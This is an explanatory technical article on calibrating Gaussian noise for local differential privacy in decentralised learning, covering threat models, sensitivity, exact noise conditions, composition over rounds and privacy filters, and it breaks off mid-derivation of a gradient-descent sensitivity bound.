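# Calibrating Gaussian noise for local differential privacy in decentralised learning, and estimating the sensitivity it depends on

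## What does local differential privacy promise when each machine holds its own data?

In decentralised learning, several machines fit one statistical model together while each keeps its own data. A typical case is a group of hospitals that are not allowed to pool their patient files. The machines work without a central server, exchanging intermediate results, such as model parameters, with their neighbours in a network. These results can reveal the data behind them, so a common safeguard is for each machine to add random noise to everything it sends. Differential privacy is the usual mathematical standard for how much protection this noise gives. The amount of noise a machine needs depends on its sensitivity, which is the most that one person's data can change what the machine sends. The exact sensitivity is rarely available for algorithms that run over many rounds.

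### Machines, messages and averaging

In decentralised learning, m machines train a model by exchanging messages over a graph. An edge joins any two machines that can communicate, and the graph is connected, so there is a path between every pair. Each machine holds its own dataset, usually with one row per person, and a current copy of the model's parameters, which is a vector of numbers. *Unified Privacy Guarantees for Decentralized Learning via Matrix Factorization* (Bellet, Cyffers and colleagues, 2025) describes decentralised gradient descent, which trains the model in rounds. In each round, a machine computes a gradient on its own records, which is the direction in which the model's error grows fastest, and moves its parameters a small step in the opposite direction. It sends the resulting vector to its neighbours and receives theirs, then replaces its parameters with a weighted average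 of these vectors, including its own.

The weights form the m × m mixing matrix W, whose entry w_ij is the weight that machine i gives to the message from machine j. The entry is zero if the two machines have no link. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Decentralized Quantile Regression for Feature-Distributed Massive Datasets with Privacy Guarantees*, require every row and every column of W to sum to one, a common condition in this field. Repeated averaging then brings all machines to the mean of their starting values. Suppose three machines in a line start with the numbers 3, 6 and 12. Each end machine gives weight 2/3 to its own number and 1/3 to the middle machine's, while the middle machine weights all three equally. One averaging step gives 4, 7 and 10, a second gives 5, 7 and 9, and further steps bring the numbers closer to the mean, 7. Sparser networks generally take more steps to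 approach the mean.

The same three machines show why raw messages are unsafe. The first machine has no link to the third, but it receives 6 and then 7 from the middle machine. Whoever operates the first machine and knows the weights can write 7 = (3 + 6 + x)/3 and solve for x = 12, the third machine's private number.

El Mrini, Cyffers and Bellet (2024) built a general attack on this idea in *Privacy Attacks in Decentralized Learning*. Each message the attacker receives is a linear equation in the other machines' private values, and the attacker solves as much of the system as the network's shape allows. Real training is harder to attack because gradients change from round to round, which adds unknowns. The attack therefore treats each machine's gradient as roughly constant, a fair approximation near the end of training and with a small step size. On a line of 31 machines, with the attacker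 at one end and a single image on each of the others, it recovered informative copies of images up to 28 links away for a simple classifier, and accurate ones up to 26 links away for a small neural network. One image per machine favours the attacker, but other attacks can separate gradients summed over several records, so distance in the network cannot replace noise.

### What ε and δ bound

Two datasets are neighbouring if they differ in one record. A randomised algorithm M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

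Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The probabilities are over the noise inside M, and the datasets are fixed. "Output" means everything the observer sees, which in a network may be many messages.

When δ = 0, the inequality means that no output is more than e^ε times as likely under one dataset as under its neighbour. That factor is about 1.1 for ε = 0.1, 2.7 for ε = 1 and 148 for ε = 5. If an observer already has every record but one, and has narrowed the last one down to two equally likely candidates, then with ε = 1 no output can make the observer more than 73% sure of either. Because the inequality must hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, the bound does not depend on what else the observer knows.

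The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, 2025) gives an equivalent definition in terms of an observer's errors. An observer trying to decide whether a person's record is in the data raises a false alarm with probability P_FP and misses the record with probability P_FN. Differential privacy guarantees that e^ε · P_FP + P_FN ≥ 1 − δ, and that the same inequality holds with P_FP and P_FN swapped. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an observer who accepts a 5% rate of false alarms must miss the record at least 86% of the time when it is present. With ε = 5, the same observer could miss it less than 1% of the time. An actual attack may be much less accurate than the bound permits, but at ε = 5 the guarantee no longer rules out an accurate one.

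The second number, δ, is an allowance for outputs on which the e^ε factor fails. It has to be tiny, because an algorithm that publishes the entire dataset with probability δ, and otherwise publishes nothing, satisfies the definition with ε = 0. Gaussian noise fails less drastically, since its δ covers rare draws far out in the tail of the bell curve, where the ratio of the two probabilities gradually rises above e^ε.

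### Who adds the noise, and who is watching

The definition does not specify who runs M. In the central model, people give their raw records to a curator, who computes on them and releases only noisy results. The adversary is whoever reads those results. *Threat Models for Differential Privacy*, a post from the US standards agency NIST, explains that this model assumes the curator will not look at the data, share it or be hacked, because differential privacy does not protect raw records on a hacked server.

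The local model needs no trusted curator. In its older form, each person holds exactly one record and randomises it before anyone collects it. *Locally Private Gaussian Estimation* (Joseph, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) uses this form. Every participant runs a differentially private algorithm on a database with a single element, so any two values the person might hold count as "neighbouring". The classic example is randomised response, in which a person asked a yes-or-no question gives the true answer with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and the opposite answer otherwise. For ε = ln 3, about 1.1, the probability of a true answer is three in four. If 300 of 1,000 people have "yes" as their true answer, the expected number of reported yeses is 225 + 175 = 400. The analyst, who knows the rule, subtracts the 250 yeses expected if everyone's true answer were no, then doubles the remainder to get 300.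 Any single answer is only weak evidence about the person who gave it, whether the adversary is the collecting server or someone who intercepts the answers.

The best-known deployments, including Google's RAPPOR system and Apple's data collection, use this one-record form. *Local Node Differential Privacy* (Raskhodnikova, Smith and colleagues, 2026) still describes the local model as one in which each client randomises its data before collection. This reduces accuracy, because every participant adds enough noise to protect its own data without relying on noise from others.

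Work on decentralised learning often uses the name "local differential privacy" for a guarantee that falls between the central and strictly local ones. In Xiao and colleagues' definition, machine j holds a dataset D_j with many records, and M is the randomised procedure that turns D_j into messages. The privacy inequality must hold for any two versions of D_j that differ in one record. The definition therefore treats the machine as a trusted curator of its own records and the rest of the network as untrusted. For example, a hospital's staff can still see their patients' files, while the noise limits what anyone else can learn about a single record from the hospital's messages.

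Local differential privacy limits what everybody else, taken together, can learn about a participant's data. Sabater, Ben Mokhtar and Ramon (2025), in *Dropout-Robust Mechanisms for Differentially Private and Fully Decentralized Mean Estimation*, define the transcript as the full list of messages exchanged, and note that privacy against an adversary who reads all of it is equivalent to local differential privacy. The same is true if an adversary controls every other machine. In both cases, the participant's own noise is its only protection.

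In the older model, each person sends something that depends on a single record, so the noise must hide all of it. When a machine holds 1,000 records, the noise only has to hide one record's contribution to the total. The guarantee does not hide facts about the dataset as a whole, so an observer may learn that a hospital's patients are mostly over seventy. It is also weaker for a person who appears in several records. Under the standard rule for groups, which *Beyond Membership* (Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues, 2025) restates, k records together get a bound of kε and a larger δ. Someone with ten visits on file at ε = 0.5 per record therefore has a guarantee of ε = 5.

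Some researchers relax the pessimistic assumption that an adversary reads every message. Under pairwise network differential privacy, the adversary is one of the machines and sees only the messages it sends or receives. Contributions from elsewhere in the network reach it mixed with other machines' noise. Bellet and colleagues computed the resulting bounds on several real and synthetic graphs. For machines one or two links from the adversary, where earlier accounting had found no gain over the local model, their accounting cut the computed privacy loss by up to a factor of ten. This gain holds only if the adversary cannot listen in on other links or recruit more machines. Local differential privacy needs no such condition, which is a good reason to keep it as the baseline even where it reduces accuracy.

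### Rows, columns and what counts as one record

Data can be split across the machines in two ways. In a sample split, each machine holds complete records of different people (or, in an example from Xiao and colleagues, readings from different air-quality stations). Each record is a full row, and each person normally appears on only one machine.

With a feature split, all machines hold data on the same people but in different columns. For example, one clinic has a patient's blood pressure and another has the psychiatric diagnoses. A record on machine j is the part of the row stored there, and the local guarantee for machine j covers a change in that part alone. If a person's whole row changes, the messages of all m machines may change, and an observer of the network sees m noisy messages about the same person. In the worst case the separate bounds add up, to m times ε for equal budgets. A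 hospital group that quotes ε to a patient whose details are held by eight clinics would therefore understate the worst-case bound, which is 8ε.

The layout also affects what the machines send each other. Under a sample split, a message is typically a vector of model parameters, with no entry that belongs to any one person. In the feature-split method of Xiao and colleagues, every prediction needs all the columns, so no machine can compute one alone. The machines instead pass around a vector with one entry per person. Each entry is a running estimate of the average contribution that the machines' columns make to that person's prediction. The method also gives every machine the outcome variable, which is the quantity the model predicts. The privacy guarantee covers only the columns particular to each machine, so it excludes the outcome variable.

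### What happens to a message after release

If M is (ε, δ)-differentially private, then so is the result of applying any function to its output, as long as the function does not use the data again. Decentralised learning constantly relies on this post-processing property. Neighbours can average, forward or store a noisy message without weakening the privacy bound. In the algorithm of Xiao and colleagues, the machines run several averaging steps between gradient steps, and adding noise once is enough for all of them.

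Post-processing applies only if the machine does not use its raw data again, a condition that is easy to break in code. Bellet and colleagues add the noise in the gradient step, so the parameters a machine carries into the averaging are already noisy. If the machine also kept a noise-free copy of its parameters and mixed it into later messages, it would be using the raw data again.

Each new gradient uses the raw data again, and every round therefore adds to the privacy loss. An adversary who keeps the transcript can use the messages from every round, so a guarantee for one round is a poor guide to the total loss over a hundred. Published guarantees often cover only one round. The theorem of Xiao and colleagues holds "within each iteration", and *A Joint Power-Privacy Control Framework for Decentralized Learning* (2026) states its guarantee for each transmitted update and each communication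 round. A reader comparing two papers that both report ε = 1 should first check whether each figure covers one round or the whole run.

### Replacing a record, or adding and removing one

Two datasets can "differ in one record" in two ways. Under replacement, one record takes the place of another and the size of the dataset stays the same. Under the add/remove convention, one dataset has a record that the other lacks. Pradhan and colleagues base the choice on what must stay secret, since add/remove protects membership (whether a person is in the data), while replacement protects what a known member's record contains, such as a diagnosis.

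Most software libraries for private training do their accounting under add/remove. An (ε, δ) guarantee under add/remove implies only a (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ) guarantee under replacement, so ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 become ε = 2 and δ of about 0.000037. Pradhan and colleagues replaced one record in each dataset with one they had designed, trained models with differential privacy, and measured how well an attacker could tell which version of the dataset the training had used. The leakage could exceed the ε reported under add/remove, but it stayed in line with the ε computed for replacement.

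The conversion does not generally work in the other direction, as *Managing Correlations in Data and Privacy Demand* (2025) points out. For example, an algorithm that publishes the exact number of records is perfectly private under replacement, which never changes that number, but fails under add/remove. *Differentially Private Multi-Sampling from Distributions* (2024) gives a related reason for preferring replacement, which treats the size of the dataset as public, whereas add/remove implicitly assumes that it is not. Bellet and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues both work with datasets of fixed size in which one record changes, and replacement is the natural default for machines whose record counts are public.

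### The l2 sensitivity

Let f be the function that a machine would compute if it added no noise. Its l2 sensitivity is

Δ = max ‖f(D) − f(D′)‖₂,

where the maximum runs over all pairs of neighbouring datasets and ‖·‖₂ is ordinary Euclidean length. Gaussian noise calls for this norm, and the standard deviation it needs is proportional to Δ. The choice of neighbours matters here as well. For a table of counts in which each person falls into one cell, adding or removing someone moves one count by 1, so Δ = 1. Replacing someone can lower one count and raise another, and Δ = √2.

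Suppose a machine holds 1,000 records, each a vector of length at most 1, and sends their average. Replacing the record x with x′ changes the average by (x′ − x)/1,000. Two such vectors are farthest apart when both have length 1 and point in opposite directions. The distance between them is then 2, so Δ = 2/1,000 = 0.002. A person in the older local model who sent a single such vector would have Δ = 2 and need a thousand times as much noise for the same ε and δ. If the machine instead divides the sum of its records by a fixed, public 1,000, then under the add/remove convention, adding or removing one record changes the result by at most 0.001.

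The maximum in the definition is taken over all datasets the machine might have held, including ones it never will. If all 1,000 records are zero vectors, replacing one of them moves the average by at most 0.001, half the value of Δ. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal give this smaller quantity its standard name, local sensitivity, where "local" means "at this particular dataset" and has nothing to do with local differential privacy. Scaling the noise to the local sensitivity can reveal something about the private records, because the local sensitivity depends on them and a change in the amount of noise can be visible.

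The sensitivity Δ = 0.002 was easy to calculate because the message was a plain average and every record's length had a known limit. Without that limit, Δ is infinite. One mistyped row of length 5,000 would shift the average by about 5, and no finite amount of Gaussian noise would be enough to hide every possible row. Joseph and colleagues faced this problem with data drawn from a Gaussian distribution, which has no largest possible value. Gradients have the same problem when nothing in the model or the data limits their length.

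## How much Gaussian noise does a sensitivity bound require, in one round and over many?

Once its sensitivity Δ is known, a machine protects a message by adding independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ to every coordinate. The required σ is proportional to Δ, so the task is to find the noise multiplier σ/Δ for a given ε and δ. The formula that most papers quote adds more noise than necessary at small ε and too little to guarantee privacy at large ε. An exact condition has been available since 2018. Over many rounds, the noise required depends much more on how the privacy loss is added up than on whether the formula or the exact condition is used.

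Gaussian noise is a poor choice for a single number. In *The magic of Gaussian noise*, Ted compares it with Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. To protect a count with sensitivity 1 at ε = 1, Laplace noise needs a standard deviation of about 1.4 and achieves δ = 0, while Gaussian noise needs about 3.73 and only achieves δ = 0.00001. Gaussian noise is better for long vectors because it grows only with the Euclidean length of the change, whereas Laplace noise must grow with the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates. If one person can change each of k counts by 1, the sensitivity is k for Laplace noise and √k for Gaussian noise, and at these privacy levels Gaussian noise is smaller from k = 8 upwards. Messages in decentralised learning may have thousands of coordinates, well above that threshold.

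### The classical rule

Take two neighbouring datasets D and D′ whose noise-free messages lie a distance r apart. Gaussian noise spreads equally in all directions, so only its component along the line joining the two messages helps an observer tell them apart. The problem therefore reduces to two bell curves on a line, centred at 0 and r, both with standard deviation σ. The privacy loss at an output y is the logarithm of how much more likely y is under D than under D′:

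L(y) = ln(p(y) / p′(y)) = (r² − 2ry) / (2σ²).

If the data are D, then y is Gaussian with mean 0, and L is also Gaussian, with mean η = r²/(2σ²) and variance 2η (Balle and Wang, 2018, *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*). The worst case is r = Δ.

The usual proof asks that L exceed ε with probability at most δ. This is enough for (ε, δ)-differential privacy, because outputs with L ≤ ε obey the e^ε factor and all the others together have probability at most δ. With r = Δ, the loss exceeds ε when the noise lands more than t standard deviations to one side, where

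t = εσ/Δ − Δ/(2σ).

A standard bound on the Gaussian tail puts the probability of this at no more than e^(−t²/2) / (t√(2π)). Now write σ = cΔ/ε, with c still to be chosen. Then t = c − ε/(2c), and t² is at least c² − ε, so the probability is at most

e^(−c²/2) · e^(ε/2) / (t√(2π)).

Choosing c = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) makes the first factor 0.8δ. The proof then needs 0.8·e^(ε/2) to be no larger than t√(2π). For ε up to 1 the left side is at most 1.32, and at δ = 0.00001 the right side is about 11.9, so the condition holds with plenty of room. The result is the classical rule,

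σ = Δ√(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

In the course notes *Lecture 3*, Liu (2026) counts both tails of the noise and gets a constant of 2 instead of 1.25, which requires slightly more noise.

The proof needs a limit on ε because, as ε increases, e^(ε/2) grows exponentially while t shrinks. For very small δ the inequality still holds somewhat beyond ε = 1, but the condition ε ≤ 1 is simple and works for practically any δ. At ε = 10 and δ = 0.00001, the probability that L exceeds ε is almost seven times δ, so the argument fails.

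The classical rule can still give enough noise where its proof fails. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, found that at δ = 0.00001 it gives enough noise up to ε of about 8.43 and too little beyond that. Any rule that shrinks the noise in proportion to 1/ε must eventually give too little, because for small δ the required σ never falls below Δ/√(2ε), which shrinks more slowly. Zhao and colleagues list a dozen papers from 2014 to 2018 that used a classical rule where it gives too little noise. In one typical case, with ε = 10 and δ = 0.01, the rule gives a σ of 0.3108Δ, but the minimum is 0.3501Δ. The true ε at that δ is then about 11.9, so the stated guarantee is false, though the error is modest. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2024), in *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy*, give 2 to 10 as the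 conventional range of ε for private machine learning, all of which is outside the range that the classical proof covers.

### The exact condition

Balle and Wang found two sources of waste in the classical proof. One is the tail bound, which they replace with the Gaussian distribution function Φ(x), the probability that a standard Gaussian draw is at most x. The other is the demand that L exceed ε with probability at most δ. That demand charges the full probability of every bad output to δ, whereas the definition of differential privacy charges only the part above e^ε times the output's probability under D′. Subtracting the permitted part gives a condition that is both sufficient and necessary. Gaussian noise satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy exactly when

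Φ(Δ/(2σ) − εσ/Δ) − e^ε · Φ(−Δ/(2σ) − εσ/Δ) ≤ δ.

The left side is the smallest δ that the noise can guarantee at that ε. It depends on σ and Δ only through the noise multiplier and falls as the multiplier rises, so a binary search quickly finds the smallest multiplier that meets a target δ. No formula in elementary functions gives it directly. For ε = 1 and a target of δ = 0.00001, a multiplier of 3 gives 0.00021, which is too large, and 4 gives 0.0000029, which is smaller than necessary. The midpoint, 3.5, gives 0.000027, still too large, and 3.75 gives 0.0000092, just small enough. A few more halvings lead to 3.73.

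The classical rule gives 4.84 for the same ε and δ. Its noise has about 1.7 times the variance of the exact minimum, and a machine that uses it at a nominal ε = 1 achieves ε of about 0.75. The excess grows as ε falls, because the classical σ tends to infinity as ε approaches 0, while Zhao and colleagues show that the exact minimum stays below a finite limit, about 0.4Δ/δ for small δ. For devices that cannot run the search, they also derive closed-form formulas that come close to the exact value.

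The exact condition is the best possible only for independent Gaussian noise of equal size in every coordinate, and noise of another shape can do better. *Mind the Gap* (2026) mixes several Gaussians whose centres depend on the sensitivity, and reports substantially less noise at large ε. *Better Gaussian Mechanism using Correlated Noise* (Lebeda, 2024) adds one shared noise draw to all coordinates when the message is a set of d counts and neighbours differ by adding or removing a record. This reduces the standard deviation per count by a factor approaching two as d grows. Both methods still require knowing how far one record can move the message.

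### Gaussian differential privacy

The exact condition depends on the sensitivity and the noise only through the ratio Δ/σ. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) turns this ratio, called μ, into a privacy measure. An algorithm satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy if telling any two neighbouring datasets apart from its output is at least as hard as telling from a single draw whether a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 has mean 0 or μ. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ satisfies this definition for μ = Δ/σ, and for no smaller μ.

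The definition translates directly into the errors of an observer. An observer who accepts a false-alarm rate of α must miss the record with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With the multiplier 3.73, μ is 0.268, and an observer with a 5% false-alarm rate misses the record at least 92% of the time. The pair ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 alone guarantees only 86%, although the noise is the same. Kulynych and colleagues show that this gap has practical consequences. When they chose the noise to meet a target attack rate directly, without going through ε, they needed up to half as much of it.

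To convert μ into the usual pair, choose any ε and compute

δ(ε) = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

This is Balle and Wang's condition with μ in place of Δ/σ, so each value of μ determines a curve of (ε, δ) pairs. At μ = 0.268, δ is about 0.004 at ε = 0.5, 0.00001 at ε = 1, and below 10⁻¹⁴ at ε = 2.

Converting from ε and δ back to μ gives a much weaker guarantee. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) proves that, for every ε and every δ above zero, some algorithm satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy but not Gaussian differential privacy for any finite μ. One such algorithm publishes its whole dataset with probability δ. Even ε = 1 with δ = 0 guarantees only μ = 1.23, more than four times the value for Gaussian noise calibrated to ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. It therefore makes sense to track the guarantee in μ and convert to ε and δ once,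 at the end.

### What a wrong Δ does to ε

Because μ = Δ/σ, an error in Δ changes μ by the same factor. Suppose a machine's sensitivity is estimated as 1, and it adds noise with σ = 3.73 to obtain ε = 1 at δ = 0.00001. If the true sensitivity is 2, the true μ is 0.536, and the conversion formula gives ε of about 2.15 at the same δ. If ε is instead held at 1, δ rises a thousandfold, to about 0.01. Both pairs describe the same loss of protection, so doubling the sensitivity "roughly doubles ε" only if δ is held fixed.

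Underestimating Δ slightly does little harm, since an estimate 10% too low raises ε from 1 to 1.12. A large underestimate weakens the guarantee severely. If the true sensitivity is ten times the estimate, ε becomes 14.4, and the observer with a 5% false-alarm rate may miss the record only 15% of the time. If the machine overestimates Δ, the guarantee still holds, but the machine adds more noise than necessary.

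It is easy to get the sensitivity wrong by a factor of two, because the two conventions for neighbouring datasets can differ by that much. In Lebeda's example, a sum of vectors of length at most C, the sensitivity is C under add/remove and 2C under replacement. If a machine sets Δ = C when the guarantee is meant to cover replacement of a record, it uses half the true sensitivity. The actual ε is then 2.15 instead of the stated 1, even though the noise code is correct.

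### From one round to many

Every round adds to the privacy loss, so a run needs a bound on the total. Basic composition, the simplest way to get one, adds up the ε values and the δ values separately. After 100 rounds at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 each, it gives ε = 100 and δ = 0.001, a guarantee too weak to be useful.

For Gaussian noise this sum is far too pessimistic. Divide each round's message by its own σ_t, so that the noise in every round has standard deviation 1, and stack the rescaled messages into one long vector. In round t, a change of record moves the rescaled message by at most μ_t = Δ_t/σ_t. It moves the stacked vector by at most the Euclidean combination of these distances, so all the rounds together behave like one Gaussian release with

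μ_total = √(μ₁² + μ₂² + … + μ_T²).

Dong and colleagues prove this, including for rounds that depend on earlier outputs. The 100 rounds at ε = 1 then have a total μ of 10 × 0.268 = 2.68. This corresponds to ε = 14.4 at δ = 0.00001, which is much less than 100 but still a weak guarantee. Underestimating Δ tenfold in a single round gives the same privacy loss. A paper that states its guarantee per round may report ε = 1 for a run whose total ε is 14.4.

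The same calculation can start from a total budget and give the noise for each round. The table below gives the noise multiplier that each round needs for a total of ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. Under basic composition, each of the T rounds gets 1/T of the total ε and δ.

| Rounds | Basic composition, classical rule | Basic composition, exact condition | Adding up μ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.84 | 3.73 | 3.73 |
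| 10 | 53 | 36 | 11.8 |
| 100 | 572 | 362 | 37.3 |
| 1,000 | 6,106 | 3,619 | 118 |

At 100 rounds, switching from the classical rule to the exact condition reduces the noise by about a third. Changing how the privacy loss is added up across rounds reduces it almost tenfold further, because the noise then grows with the square root of the number of rounds. In the earlier example, a machine sends the average of 1,000 vectors of length at most 1, so Δ = 0.002. If it does this in each of 100 rounds, the standard deviation of the noise added to each coordinate must be 1.14 under the method that requires the most noise and 0.075 under the one that requires the least. For comparison, the average has a length of at most 1.

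Other methods lie between these extremes. *Lecture 6*, from another course on differential privacy, covers one of them, the advanced composition theorem, which also gives growth with the square root of T when ε per round is small. The theorem works with (ε, δ) pairs, so its bound is somewhat loose. If I split δ evenly between the rounds and the theorem's own allowance, and use the classical rule within each round, I get a multiplier of about 300 for 100 rounds.

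Rényi differential privacy, a measure based on the moments of the privacy loss, adds up Gaussian rounds exactly. As *Shifted Interpolation for Differential Privacy* (2024) restates, μ-Gaussian privacy implies a Rényi bound of αμ²/2 for every order α above 1, and these bounds add over the rounds. The final conversion to (ε, δ) loosens the bound. For the run whose exact ε is 1, the simplest formula, ε = αμ²/2 + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1), gives 1.32 at the best α.

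Papers on decentralised learning add up privacy loss over rounds in different ways, so the same noise can be reported with different privacy guarantees. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Dyn-D2P* that a 2021 method, DP²-SGD, used basic composition, while its successors used Rényi accounting or the related moments accountant. Their algorithm adds up μ² over rounds, which lets them give later rounds a larger share of the privacy budget.

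Errors in Δ also accumulate through the sum of squares. If the true sensitivity is twice the assumed one in every round, the total μ doubles and ε rises from 1 to 2.15, exactly as in a single round. If it is ten times the assumed one in just one round out of 100, that round contributes about as much to μ² as the other 99 combined. The sum of squares rises from 100 units to 199, and the total ε rises from 1 to about 1.46.

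The same arithmetic gives a tighter bound for a person whose data is split across several machines. With eight clinics at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 each, adding the ε values gives 8. If all eight use Gaussian noise, the total μ is √8 × 0.268 = 0.758, which corresponds to ε of about 3.2 at δ = 0.00001.

### Random subsets of records

Machines often compute a gradient on a random subset of their records in each round, mainly to save time. This also helps privacy, because a record that is not in the subset has no effect on the message, and the observer does not know which records were in it. If each record enters with probability q, a round that is (ε, δ)-private for the records it uses is (ε′, qδ)-private for the whole dataset, with

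ε′ = ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)).

For q = 0.1, ε = 1 becomes 0.16.

With subsampling, the output is a mixture of two cases, record in and record out, so the simple sum of squares no longer applies. *Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers* (2026), which uses that sum for plain Gaussian steps, notes that subsampled ones need a modified calculation. Dong and colleagues derived a limit for many rounds with a small q, in which the total is approximately

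μ_total ≈ q√T · √(2(e^(μ²)·Φ(1.5μ) + 3Φ(−0.5μ) − 2)),

where μ = Δ/σ is the value for one round without subsampling. When μ is small, this is close to q√T·μ, so subsampling reduces the total by roughly the factor q. For finite runs, Kulynych and colleagues recommend numerical programs called accountants, which compute the (ε, δ) curve almost exactly. The user then searches for the smallest σ that meets the target, as in the single-round case.

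Subsampling reduces the noise in the average gradient by less than the noise multiplier suggests. With q = 0.1 and 100 rounds, the approximation gives a multiplier of about 4.1 for a total of ε = 1, against 37.3 without subsampling. But a machine with 1,000 records then sums only about 100 gradients per round, so it divides the noisy sum by 100 instead of 1,000 to get the average. In units of the sum's sensitivity, the noise in the average is 0.041 with subsampling and 0.037 without it. Subsampling is still useful because it cuts the computation in each round by nine tenths, but here it makes the average slightly noisier.

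The formulas also require the machine to make a fresh random choice in every round and keep that choice secret. A bound computed for independent sampling therefore does not cover code that shuffles the records once and then works through them in order.

### When later rounds depend on earlier ones

The gradient in round 50 of training depends on the current parameters, which depend on all the earlier noisy messages. Composition theorems allow this dependence under a condition stated by Dong and colleagues. For every possible transcript of the earlier rounds, the next round must satisfy its own privacy bound, which is set in advance, with that transcript held fixed.

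The noise scale may therefore change during the run. Suppose a machine can prove a sensitivity bound Δ_t that depends on its current parameters, which are a function of the transcript. It can set σ_t = Δ_t/μ_t, with μ_t chosen beforehand. Then σ_t is also a function of the transcript, so replacing one record while holding the transcript fixed leaves σ_t unchanged. The two possible messages are again Gaussians with the same standard deviation and means at most Δ_t apart, so the single-round calculation applies.

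Messages from a machine's neighbours count as part of the transcript. They depend on the neighbours' data and on what the machine has already released, but not directly on its raw records, so the machine can use them to choose its step size or noise without any additional privacy loss for those records.

A noise scale computed from the raw data needs its own proof of privacy. Replacing a record may change σ_t as well as the message, so the two Gaussians can differ in width, and the formula for two shifted Gaussians of equal width does not apply.

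### Privacy filters

A machine may choose each round's budget during the run, for example by allocating more to rounds in which the model is still improving. The values μ_t then depend on the transcript, so the theorem with bounds fixed in advance does not apply. In 2016, Rogers, Roth, Ullman and Vadhan introduced privacy filters for this case. A filter is a stopping rule that ends the run before any release that would take the total over a preset limit.

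For Gaussian noise the rule is simple. Before round t, the machine computes

μ₁² + … + μ_t²

including the planned μ_t, and goes ahead only if the sum is at most μ_total². With a limit of 0.268, 60 rounds at μ = 0.02 use 0.024 of the available 0.0718. The machine could then decide, on the basis of the transcript, to run 19 more rounds at μ = 0.05 before the filter stops it.

Choosing each μ_t after seeing the earlier rounds causes no additional privacy loss here. An observer could watch a randomly moving point that has either no drift or a drift of speed 1. Over a time μ_t², the point's movement has standard deviation μ_t and mean 0 or μ_t². Dividing by μ_t gives a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and mean 0 or μ_t, which is the evidence from one round. The observer can therefore reproduce the entire run by cutting the path into consecutive pieces, choosing each piece's duration after seeing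 the previous ones. If the durations never add up to more than μ_total², the run is a function of one path of duration μ_total². Watching that whole path is equivalent to seeing a single Gaussian release with parameter μ_total, and post-processing cannot reveal more than that.

The machine must base both the budgets and any decision to stop early on the transcript. If it stops because the error on its raw records has stopped falling, the length of the run reveals information that the filter has not counted. The filter also depends on the sensitivity bound it receives. If the machine enters half the true Δ_t in every round, the recorded total reaches the limit of 0.268 when the true total is 0.536, and a run with a stated budget of ε = 1 ends at ε = 2.15.

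## Why is the sensitivity of an iterative update hard to compute?

All of these calculations start from a known sensitivity Δ. A machine cannot measure Δ by experimenting on its own records. If it replaces each of its 1,000 records in turn and recomputes its message, it tests only datasets nearly identical to its own, but Δ must hold for all the others too. Establishing this requires a proof, with assumptions about the records and about the function that turns them into a message.

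### Data without a limit

Even a plain average has finite sensitivity only if the records are bounded in size, and statistical theory often makes a weaker assumption. For example, Xiao and colleagues assume that the features are sub-Gaussian, which means that extreme values are at least as rare as under some Gaussian distribution. The largest of 1,000 standard Gaussian draws is typically a little above 3, but sensitivity depends on every possible value, however improbable. The sensitivity of the average is therefore infinite, no matter how many records the machine holds.

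The maximum length of a gradient depends on the model. In logistic regression, the gradient for one record is its feature vector multiplied by a number between −1 and 1, so it can be about as long as the feature vector. With squared error, the gradient is (w·x − y)x, and its length grows with the square of the features and with the parameters w.

Some methods get a finite sensitivity by weakening the privacy guarantee. Cen, Wang and Cho (2026), in *Federated Estimation of Loading Spaces in Tensor Factor Models under Differential Privacy*, note that two earlier methods for finding the main directions of variation in unbounded data protect privacy only with high probability, and only if the replacement record is a fresh draw from the same distribution. These guarantees exclude the very unusual records that are easiest to recognise. Wu, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Bolt-on Differential Privacy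 for Scalable Stochastic Gradient Descent-based Analytics*, instead rescale every feature vector to length at most 1, which limits the logistic gradient to length 1. Another method, clipping, shortens any gradient longer than a chosen maximum to that maximum.

### How a record's influence accumulates

A limit on each gradient bounds the sensitivity of one step. Sensitivity over many steps is harder to compute because changing one record alters the parameters, which then alters the next gradient, even for the records that stayed the same.

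Take a machine with n records that runs gradient descent alone, without noise:

w_{t+1} = w_t − (η/n) · Σ ∇ℓ(w_t; x_i).

Here ℓ is the loss on one record and η is the step size. We assume that the gradient of ℓ has length at most L, and that ℓ is β-smooth, so moving the parameters by a distance r changes the gradient by at most βr. We also assume that ℓ is λ-strongly convex, meaning that its curvature is at least λ in every direction. Adding the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖², where w is the parameter vector, makes a convex loss λ-strongly convex. The gradient of a strongly convex loss grows without limit far from the minimum, so L exists only if the parameters stay in a bounded region. Wu and colleagues project the parameters back into such a region whenever they leave it, and this projection cannot push two runs further apart.

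Now run the algorithm from the same starting point on two datasets, D with the record x and D′ with x′ in its place. Let G(w) be one gradient step from w using D. The difference between the runs then splits into two parts:

w_{t+1} − w′_{t+1} = [G(w_t) − G(w′_t)] + (η/n) · [∇ℓ(w′_t; x′) − ∇ℓ(w′_t; x)].

The first bracket applies the same step to two different points. If η is at most 1/β, strong convexity brings the points closer by a factor of at least 1 − ηλ. The second bracket compares two gradients of length at most L. With d_t for the distance between the runs after t steps, this gives

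d_{t+1} ≤ (1 − ηλ) · d_t + 2ηL/n.

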